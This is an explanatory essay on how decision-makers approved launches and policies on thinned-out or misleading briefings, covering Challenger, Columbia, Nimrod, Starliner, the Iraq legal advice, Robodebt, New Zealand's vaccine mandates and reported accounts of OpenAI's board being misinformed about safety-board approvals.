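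Thiokol raised the problem in a conference call at 5.45pm with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Two Marshall managers interpreted the call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

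A second call began at 8.45pm, with 34 people on the line by the end. Thiokol's engineers went through charts they had faxed over, some of them handwritten. Bob Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not support a new temperature limit. He later accepted that he might have said such a limit could delay the launch until April.

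Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly used photographs to argue against launching, and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch. Each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody polled the engineers. When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

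The people at Marshall had not heard the argument at Thiokol, so this silence seemed like agreement to them. It worked much like a silence procedure with a deadline of a few seconds, and the objectors would have had to contradict their own bosses in front of the customer.

Lund said he changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it seemed to have to prove that it was not ready. Thiokol could not prove that the seals would fail, but the evidence was too uncertain for anyone to prove that they would hold either, so the decision depended largely on which claim had to be proved.

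Other participants remembered a calmer discussion. Hardy said anyone who wanted to speak could have done so, and Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

### Who knew by the morning?

Soon after the call, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters after the launch, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the dispute belonged at his level and had been resolved there. The table traces the dispute up to the people who approved the launch.

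| Official | Role | What he knew before the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz | Marshall's managers for the boosters and for its shuttle projects | Thiokol had advised against launching, then reversed its advice |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected at first, but there was no longer a problem |
| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the shuttle programme | Nothing about the objections |
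| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing about the objections |
| Jesse Moore | NASA's head of space flight | Nothing about the objections |

Lucas had even seen the fax in which Kilminster acknowledged that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. Lucas did not pass any of this on to Aldrich, because Reinartz was the one who reported to him. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* records Lucas's explanation that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the officials in charge of the launch.

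Thomas testified that nobody would have launched below 53°F if he had received this information. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were opposed. Both men spoke after seven people had died, so their certainty proves little about what they would have done at the time, but neither had the chance to decide with that information.

The normal paperwork could not have told them either. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problem anywhere in several inches of readiness papers for the flight. It traced several routes by which the information had disappeared during the previous year:

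- In February 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage for a readiness review and named low temperature as a concern. The version for the most senior review was a single chart, which called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.
- In July 1985, after serious damage on an earlier flight, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, but Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the waivers or the constraint.
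- Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, although engineers were still working on it. A Thiokol engineer had asked for the closure and told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy called the entry an error.

Because of that entry, even an approver who asked for every open problem would have received a list without the O-rings on it.

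NASA headquarters received one full account of the known O-ring damage in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall managers described it, called the seal critical and recommended continuing to fly. Shuttles kept flying, although the commission later judged the history in that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. This counts against explaining Challenger purely as a failure to pass information upwards, but the briefing took place five months before anyone proposed launching in freezing weather.

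### "Cannot assure that it is safe"

A second warning did reach Aldrich, but in a weaker form. Ice had built up on the launch pad overnight, and Rockwell, which made the shuttle itself, could not predict where the ice would go when the engines fired. Rocco Petrone, the head of its shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch.

One of them, Robert Glaysher, testified that he first told the 9am meeting that Rockwell could not "100 percent assure" that it was safe to fly, then restated this without the "100 percent". Aldrich remembered him declining to give an unqualified go-ahead because of a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. Another NASA official said Glaysher's statement had not sounded like Rockwell's usual objections. Aldrich's own engineers had calculated that the ice would not hit the shuttle, so he approved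 the launch.

The commission agreed that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous, and one member pointed out that "maybe" was not an answer. It found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA, which again seemed to expect a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked Rockwell whether it was for or against launching.

### Seven flights or twenty-four?

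The engineers believed that cold made the seals less reliable, and the flight history supported this belief more strongly than anyone on the call seems to have realised. Before the Challenger accident, seven flights had come back with O-rings that hot gas had damaged or leaked past. The joint temperatures for those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These seven temperatures show no obvious pattern, and one of the worst cases was the warmest.

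The pattern appears when the undamaged flights go back in. The table groups the 23 flights listed by Simonoff (1999).

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | All flights | Share with damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 72–75°F | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 | 0% |

Someone who sees only the second column learns that damage has occurred in both cool and warm weather. The last column shows that every flight below 65°F had damage, while most of the warmer ones did not. The commission counted one more undamaged warm flight, which makes 24 in all. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would be

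7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because it draws the line between cold and warm after looking at the data. But even a sceptical approver would probably have wanted an explanation.

Counting joints instead of flights also hides the pattern. A NASA chart records some erosion of the main O-ring in 6 of 171 field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. That rate, 3.5%, sounds fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the damage was concentrated in cold weather.

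In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flight history to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the launch, and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would therefore have made the launch much safer, though a 1-in-50 chance of losing the crew to this one fault would still have been alarming. No shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of 31°F, so the 13% estimate depends on how the model extrapolates the trend.

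NASA could have tried a calculation like this before the launch, but it was hostile to the method. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to estimating risks as probabilities contributed to the accident, and quotes a former head of reliability who said, "Statistics don't count for anything".

It is less clear whether anyone studied the seven damaged flights that evening. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction in which Dalal and colleagues write that a plot of those flights was important to the discussion and persuaded people that temperature had no effect. But Thiokol's charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the earlier flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. The participants probably argued about that pair, and the full plot may come from the investigation. Two flights are even worse evidence than seven, and because both had gas leaks,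 the warm one seemed to refute the engineers' argument.

### Did the engineers draw the wrong charts?

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, blamed Thiokol's charts. He pointed out that none of the 13 compared temperature with damage across all the flights, and that 92% of the temperature data was missing. He thought one graph of all the flights in order of temperature would have prevented the launch, and he accused the engineers of an "overriding intellectual failure".

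Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn this graph because they did not have the data. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the temperatures at earlier launches and other information but received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, the engineers would have had to calculate how cold the O-rings were on each flight, which depended on how long the shuttle had stood outside. The air was 64°F when the January 1985 flight took off, but its O-rings were at about 53°F.

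They also argued that Tufte graphed the wrong thing. He combined different kinds of damage into one score, but the engineers were worried about blow-by, which is hot gas leaking past an O-ring before it seals. By that measure, the colder of the two flights with known temperatures was worse. Blow-by on the warmer flight left a light grey residue around 30 to 40 degrees of a joint's circumference. On the colder flight, it left jet-black residue around 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another. Thompson had also tested O-rings between metal plates. At 100°F they stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, at 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

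This is a convincing defence of the engineers' competence, though Boisjoly was defending himself. Robison and colleagues concede that the presentation could have been better and that two flights are a weak basis for predicting a third. Some other evidence favoured launching. Thiokol had fired four test rockets with O-rings at 47 to 50°F, and the seals had held. The engineers relied on the simpler rule of not flying people in conditions far outside previous experience.

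Tufte was therefore right about what the briefing lacked, but probably wrong about why. The engineers didn't have the missing evidence because nobody had given it to them. They could have drawn a better graph only if somebody at NASA had supplied the temperatures months earlier.

The engineers were open about this gap. Boisjoly said on the call that he could not quantify his concern, and somebody mentioned that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. Their listeners seem to have treated the missing data as a weakness in the case for delay. If Thiokol had still been required to show that the launch was safe, the missing data would have been a reason to wait.

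### The last line of a slide

After Challenger, NASA invited an outside researcher to study parts of the shuttle. According to *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she focused on the tiles that protected it from heat during re-entry because the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some of the astronauts were worried about them. In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers tried to work out whether the wing would survive re-entry. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

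The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one of the engineers' slides in its 2003 report, with an analysis by Tufte. The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that the computer model had predicted deeper damage than tests had produced, but a busy manager could easily take it to mean that the tiles were safe.

The important caveat was in the last two lines of the slide. The engineers wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database", and gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches for the piece that hit Columbia and 3 cubic inches for the tests. They did not point out that the real piece was 640 times as large. They also used "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, for things as different as a model's error and potentially fatal damage.

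The shuttle's mission managers received only a short spoken summary from a manager who had attended the engineers' presentation, and they understood from it that the foam posed no danger to the flight. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide itself without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

The slide probably didn't cause the decision on its own. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing, but managers ended those efforts, so even a well-written paper would have lacked that evidence. The board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had seventeen years before.

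The slide was also mostly about the wrong part of the wing. Investigators concluded that the foam had hit a carbon panel on the front edge, not the tiles behind it. When they fired a similar piece of foam at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across. A manager who read the slide's last line first would have learned that the tile tests were nearly worthless and might have asked for photographs, but she still would not have learned that the panel had a hole in it.

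The board called NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers an illustration of its communication problems, which is a more cautious claim than saying that slides caused the accident. The Challenger case supports this caution, because Thiokol's 18 pages were reduced to one chart before PowerPoint, the software used for the Columbia slide, was on sale. Slides may encourage people to cut qualifications, but NASA had already done so without PowerPoint.

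### A safety case that looked finished

A much longer document can mislead an approver too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

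Each hazard in a safety case needs an assessment of how likely and how serious it is, and a decision about what to do. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". One hazard in both groups was a fire around a duct that carried very hot air close to the fuel system. Haddon-Cave thought this duct had probably ignited the fuel. For many of the open hazards, the company had recommended only further work.

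Representatives of three organisations met in 2004 to hand over the work. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's project team accepted this and signed off the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave also found that people generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for about thirty years. That assumption would have given them little reason to treat an open hazard as more than unfinished paperwork.

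An independent adviser who has not read the reports can make an approval less safe than having no adviser, because the project team may assume from his presence that someone has checked. In this case, one sentence giving the number of open hazards would have been enough for everyone at the meeting to see that the job was unfinished, even if they knew nothing about aircraft fires.

In the two shuttle accidents, Thiokol's engineers and the engineers who studied Columbia's wing were giving urgent advice with poor data, but BAE Systems had years to prepare the Nimrod safety case. So lack of time cannot explain all thin briefings. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, but a short one could have hidden the open hazards just as well.

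### Did later approvers learn from this?

NASA faced a similar decision in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule had carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, and some of its thrusters had failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA was not confident enough in the predictions of how the thrusters would behave, and in August it decided to send the capsule back without the astronauts. NASA's head, Bill Nelson, referred to the loss of the two shuttles when he announced the decision.

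This time NASA treated the doubt as a reason not to fly with a crew. The capsule landed safely in September, but NASA could not have known in August that it would. But the evidence that NASA has changed is mixed. Before the launch, engineers had found a small helium leak in the capsule, and managers judged it safe to fly without a repair. More leaks appeared during the flight. Caution was also much easier because another spacecraft could bring the crew home.

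### The briefings that nobody investigated

Inquiries work backwards from disasters, so they describe the briefings that came before failures. They seldom examine equally poor briefings that came before successes, though such briefings may be very common.

Testimony about Challenger suggests such omissions were common at NASA. Mulloy said his level worked on many problems that Aldrich and Moore never heard about. Hardy did not think the discussion the night before the launch was unusual for a readiness issue. Both men had an interest in making their conduct sound normal, but the flight records partly support them. Six flights in a row took off under waivers that no readiness briefing mentioned, and all six returned safely. Anyone who judged those briefings by their outcomes would have called them adequate. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian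 roulette.

Whether thin briefings are a warning sign depends on how often they also preceded successes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agency approves 200 launches, four end in disaster, and inquiries find that all four had thin briefings. If 36 of the 196 successful launches also had thin briefings, then 4 of 40 thinly briefed launches failed (10%), compared with none of the other 160. Thin briefings would then be a serious warning sign. But if all 196 successful launches had thin briefings too, the failure rate after a thin briefing is the overall rate of 2%, and the agency has no well-briefed launches to compare it with. The four inquiry reports could be identical in both cases.

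Inquiries can still establish how a particular warning got lost, because they have the drafts and the testimony. They are much weaker evidence of how much an organisation would reduce its accident rate by changing its briefings. To find out, an organisation could take a random sample of its past approvals, including the successful ones, and have reviewers who do not know the outcomes compare each briefing with what the specialists knew at the time. For the shuttle, that would have meant reading the readiness papers for the 24 earlier flights, all of which returned safely, as closely as the commission read those for Challenger's final flight.

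## What happened when ministers decided without the full advice?

Like the NASA managers who approved launches, ministers approve policies based on papers that other people have shortened. Inquiries in Britain, Australia and New Zealand have examined decisions where officials had important advice that ministers received late, in part or not at all. People in each country still dispute who was to blame. Ministers may be partly to blame, because they can ask too few questions or let staff know which answers they don't want to hear.

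### Thirteen pages of legal advice on Iraq

The British Cabinet discussed Iraq 24 times in the year before the March 2003 invasion, according to Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). But the prime minister, Tony Blair, and his foreign and defence secretaries briefed their colleagues mainly orally. Officials had written papers that Butler's committee thought excellent, but Cabinet never discussed them. The ministers, officials and military officers most closely involved did much of the work in about 25 smaller meetings. Butler's committee concluded that ministers outside this circle, with no papers to read in advance, would have found it much harder to contribute their own judgement.

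The legality of the war depended largely on a UN Security Council resolution of November 2002, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Council had to decide again before Britain could use force. On 7 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general and the government's chief legal adviser, sent Blair 13 pages on the arguments. On 17 March Cabinet received a copy of his roughly 340-word answer to a parliamentary question.

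| Issue | Goldsmith's advice to Blair, 7 March | What Cabinet received, 17 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A further UN resolution | The safest legal course | Unnecessary |
| How a court might rule | He was not confident that it would agree with him | Nothing |
| Iraq's failure to comply | The government would need strong evidence of it | "Plain" |

On 7 March Goldsmith thought there was a "reasonable case" for acting without another resolution, and by 13 March he had decided that this was the better view. He later explained that the armed forces deserved a clearer answer than "a reasonable case". So Cabinet received his actual conclusion, but not the opposing arguments or a warning that a court might accept them.

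The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It took no position on whether the war was legal, but called the way the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory". It concluded that Cabinet should have known about the legal uncertainties, and that somebody should have asked Goldsmith for written advice explaining the legal basis for the war and the risk of a challenge.

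Blair told the inquiry that ministers had wanted to know whether the attorney general thought the war was lawful, not to hold a legal debate. Goldsmith said he had attended the meeting ready to answer questions. Clare Short, then the international development secretary, said she tried to start a discussion but her colleagues told her to be quiet. The inquiry found no record of any substantive discussion of the law. Ministers who had never seen the 13 pages were poorly placed to know what to ask Goldsmith, so having him in the room was less of a safeguard than an adviser's presence usually is.

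The code of conduct for ministers already required anyone who summarised the attorney general's advice in a Cabinet paper to attach the full text. Goldsmith maintained that his parliamentary answer was not a summary of the earlier advice, and on that reading the rule did not apply. Such a rule will not protect approvers much if writers can avoid it by calling the short document something else.

The legal conclusion that Cabinet received also rested partly on a judgement by Blair, who wanted Cabinet's approval. Goldsmith's view depended on Iraq having committed further breaches, so his office asked Downing Street to confirm that Blair believed it had. Downing Street did so the next day. Chilcot's team could not establish what grounds Blair had relied on.

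### How averaging disappeared from the Robodebt proposal

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated system for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

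The Department of Human Services (DHS) designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. The law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and some of them noticed the problem early. The table combines dates from *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, published in the legal magazine LSJ, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people involved.

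| Date | Document or event | Position on new legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Legal advice to DSS | Averaging does not accord with the law |
| 16 January 2015 | DHS brief to its minister, Marise Payne | The scheme may need legislation |
| 12 February 2015 | DHS minute to Scott Morrison, the social services minister | DSS has advised that it needs legislation |
| 27 February 2015 | Mark Withnell of DHS revises the proposal | He deletes the reference to averaging |
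| 25 March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the final proposal | It needs no legislation |

On 27 February Withnell told two DSS officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He also added a sentence to the proposal stating that it would not change how the government assessed income. The anti-corruption commission found that he had intentionally misled the officials and that this was corrupt conduct. It did not refer him to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

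Deceit explains only part of what went wrong. By 25 March the two officials whom the proposal had misled knew that the scheme did involve averaging, but the misleading text stayed in because they had come to accept DHS's view that the scheme needed no new law. Some DHS staff had honestly believed this from the start, because compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort. These staff either did not notice or did not think it mattered that the officers had first looked for better information, which the software would not do.

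The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, when it investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

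Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Two mothers told the Royal Commission on the scheme that their sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

### Should the minister have asked?

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and blamed Morrison for part of this. He knew from the February minute that DSS thought the scheme needed legislation, and the March proposal reversed that position without explanation. The commission concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted to pursue it.

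Morrison rejected the findings against him, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him and Campbell of corrupt conduct. It accepted that departments often disagreed at first and settled their differences later, so Morrison had no particular reason to be surprised. The department heads' signatures served as a guarantee that experts had checked the details. The committee's members worked from summaries by the finance department and usually gave the attachments little attention. Morrison's portfolio alone had 51 proposals that year, and the committee sat for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks.

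The two inquiries were partly answering different questions. The second was looking for dishonesty, and a minister can be answerable to Cabinet for his department's mistakes without having been dishonest. It also said that Morrison should not have been expected to realise that the proposal was misleading. That seems generous, because unlike most of the committee, he had approved the February minute and could quickly have asked what had changed.

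It is less clear that asking would have helped. The anti-corruption commission thought DSS would probably have told him that it now understood better how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that. If he had asked to see the legal advice, officials would have had more trouble reassuring him, because the 2014 advice suggested that the scheme did not comply.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislation to be lawful. It also recommended that departments include any legal advice on that point in the versions they circulate to other agencies and Cabinet ministers, and that the proposal carry a statement about review by the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm. By February 2026 the government had implemented all three recommendations.

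A required statement would not have been enough on its own in 2015, because the checklist submitted with the proposal already contained the wrong answer. Ministers who ignored attachments might have ignored attached legal advice too. But officials in the finance department and elsewhere would also have received it, and any of them could have objected. Independent review would probably have helped most. The anti-corruption commission thought it very likely that competent independent advice would have stopped ministers from approving the proposal without new legislation.

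### Second vaccine doses for New Zealand's teenagers

In late 2021 New Zealand required people in many jobs to have two doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The government's vaccine advisers were worried about applying this to under-18s. A second dose of the Pfizer vaccine slightly raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and young people were very unlikely to become seriously ill with COVID-19. *Vaccination mandates in those under 18 years of age* (Town, 2021), written by the advisers' chair, recommended that the government consider requiring only one dose for work. The advice was about the mandate; the vaccine remained approved for teenagers, and the Ministry of Health still regards it as an important protection.

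Town's memo of 9 December went to Ashley Bloomfield, the head of the ministry, with copies to three other officials but no ministers. The advisers had already raised the concern in November, and Town complained that officials had not addressed it when they put that advice into practice.

The Royal Commission on New Zealand's pandemic response concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026), released on 10 March 2026, that the country had done well overall but had made some decisions without enough information. It also found that the advice on second doses had not reached ministers. The ministers it interviewed could not recall the advice, and government agencies' documents contained no evidence that anyone had sent it. The same day, the Health Ministry accepted that this was a "significant failing" (Lynch, 2026, *Health Ministry admits failure to pass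 vaccine mandate advice to ministers*).

Later that month the New Zealand Herald found a Cabinet paper from March 2022 that contained the advice. The paper was in the name of Chris Hipkins, the former COVID-19 response minister, who by 2026 led the opposition. He had recently said the ministry never passed the advice on. He now said he had forgotten the paper and denied any cover-up, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Hipkins denies misleading public over Covid vaccine risk*.

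Officials did send the advice by late March 2022, and possibly earlier. According to the New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), the ministry now considers the commission's finding incorrect because ministers received fuller advice in early 2022. The government did not identify the document containing this advice, but it may have been a briefing on vaccination rules dated 22 December 2021 and addressed to Hipkins. In *Briefing Paper Dec 2021* (2026), the ministry told Goodwin, a member of the public, that another minister, Ayesha Verrall, had received that briefing on 7 January while on duty. Officials have since searched for the covering email but have not found it, according to the Ministry of Health's *Response to your request for official information* (2026).

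Whether the advice arrived in time depends on whether the decision includes keeping the mandates as well as introducing them. Hipkins says that ministers did not have the advice when they were deciding on the mandates, and by late March 92% of 12- to 17-year-olds had received both doses and the government was lifting many of its mandates. But tens of thousands of teenagers had not yet had a second dose, and ministers could have changed the rule at any point while it was in force. A warning in January would have been much more useful than one in March. If the January briefing did contain the full advice, Hipkins's defence is considerably weaker, at least as a defence of the government as a whole.

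It is harder to judge whether the March paper made the advice prominent enough for ministers to use. *Incompetence or worse?* (Ludemann, 2026) quotes the Herald's report that Hipkins did not recommend changing the mandates in response to the advice. The minutes do not list him as present when a Cabinet committee considered the paper. A critical blog post, Kiwiblog's *Hipkins did receive advice he says he didn’t*, offers only three explanations: he had not read the paper, had forgotten the advice, or had lied. He could also have read the advice and thought it was no longer worth acting on because most teenagers were already vaccinated.

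Both main parties have an interest in how this dispute ends. On the day of the report, the health minister, Simeon Brown, said in the National Party's *COVID-19 inquiry released* (2026) that former ministers had known of advice against the mandate but that officials had not made it clear enough. Hipkins, whose party had been in power at the time, emphasised the commission's finding that ministers had never received the advice.

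The government has promised that in a future pandemic it will publish the advice behind major decisions on individual rights within five working days. Journalists and outside experts could then notice a warning that a minister had missed, but publicity may also make officials reluctant to write warnings down. During the Robodebt controversy, DHS hired the consultants PwC to review the scheme, then told them not to deliver their final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that DHS feared the report would become public. The minister had already received the same criticisms in a confidential presentation.

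### Answers that ministers did not want

The three cases involve different mixtures of the four kinds of omission.

| Case | Main omission | Other omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Cabinet received one legal conclusion and not the arguments against it | Blair and a few colleagues had the full advice, but the rest of Cabinet did not |
| Robodebt | The author of the proposal knew about averaging and removed it | Nobody obtained independent legal advice on the final version |
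| New Zealand | Officials had the advice and did not pass it on promptly | When it did reach a Cabinet paper, no recommendation to change the mandates came with it |

Ministers could at least have found the Iraq advice if it had been an annex to the Cabinet papers. New Zealand's ministers could have found the vaccine advice in the March 2022 paper, but Hipkins did not recommend changing the mandates in response to it. Attaching the evidence helps most when the summary paper also sets out what the approver needs to decide about it.

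Ministers can encourage omissions without ordering them. In January 2003 Goldsmith, who then thought Britain needed another UN resolution, said so in a note to Blair. One of Blair's aides wrote on the note that Downing Street had specifically said it did not need further advice that week. The remark may have been only about timing, but a lawyer who learned of it would know that his view was unwelcome.

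Morrison's signals were more public. In January 2015 he told an interviewer that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to the Royal Commission's report, as reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The anti-corruption commission accepted his evidence that he never said he wanted to avoid new legislation, and all the current and former officials it questioned about this agreed that he had not said so to them. It put more weight on a rushed timetable and on pressure from a senior DHS official, Malisa Golightly. But officials already reluctant to deliver bad news may not need an instruction. They could have worked out from the interview and the savings target that a warning about legislation would be unpopular.

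There is no comparable evidence that New Zealand's ministers discouraged the vaccine advice. If Hipkins's memory is accurate, their case shows a different problem with spoken advice. *Hipkins says ministers were not given key vaccine risk advice* (Lynch, 2026) quotes him as saying that when Cabinet extended Auckland's lockdown in 2021, Bloomfield argued for the extension in the meeting, although the Cabinet paper contained different advice. An inquiry with only the Cabinet paper would conclude that ministers had ignored their adviser.

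Approvers who are responsible only for what they knew can benefit from staying uninformed. In January 2003, Michael Wood, the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, warned Foreign Secretary Jack Straw in writing that invading Iraq without Security Council authority would be unlawful. Straw wrote back that he noted the advice but did not accept it. His reply showed that he had read the warning, so he could not later credibly claim ignorance of it.

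## What is known about approvals inside AI companies?

Royal commissions and accident boards could demand an organisation's papers and question the people who wrote them. Outsiders studying how AI companies approve decisions must rely mostly on a lawsuit, journalists, and former directors and employees, several of whom left on bad terms. Most of what they know concerns OpenAI. Some of it is sworn testimony, and some consists of claims that nobody has tested in public.

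### Three features, one approval

When OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-4 model in late 2022, the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with its investor Microsoft, reviewed the company's releases. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

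IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar account from Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker. According to Farrow, Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety panel had not approved the most controversial features.

The two accounts agree, but both may come from Toner, so they should not count as independent evidence. She voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and has an interest in showing that she was right. But she is unlikely to have misunderstood something as simple as whether the panel had approved three features or one. She made a broader accusation herself in a 2024 podcast, saying that Altman had several times given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes", as Fortune (2024) reported.

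If the story is right, the directors received a false statement about someone else's approval, which could have reassured them much as QinetiQ's support probably reassured the Nimrod project team. But such a claim is also among the easiest to check. Toner only had to ask for the paperwork, which she could do without understanding GPT-4.

The directors seem to have heard nothing before another release that winter, that of ChatGPT. Toner said they "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to a second article in Fortune (2024). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk was suing Altman.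 Toner has no such tie, so her agreement with Zilis gives the claim some support.

### A test in India

Hagey also reported that Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened. According to a letter to Altman from the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan, Microsoft reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and journalists began asking questions.

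Microsoft's reversal is better evidence than a former director's recollection, because the company had strong reason to keep denying the test. But it does not establish what Altman knew at the time or when he could have told the directors, so those points still depend on reporters' sources. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led the directors to fire him.

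Microsoft was also one of the two companies behind the Deployment Safety Board, which should have approved the test in India. A review process that controls a developer's releases can still fail if a partner already has the model and starts using it. The directors could have asked about every item on the board's agenda without learning about the test, because nobody had put it there.

### Did the lawyers clear it?

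The best evidence about a false claim of clearance comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft watched a video of her testimony. According to techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she said no.

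Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Like Toner, she went to the supposed source of the clearance. She knows first-hand what Altman told her, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided, and his own testimony would be stronger evidence on that point.

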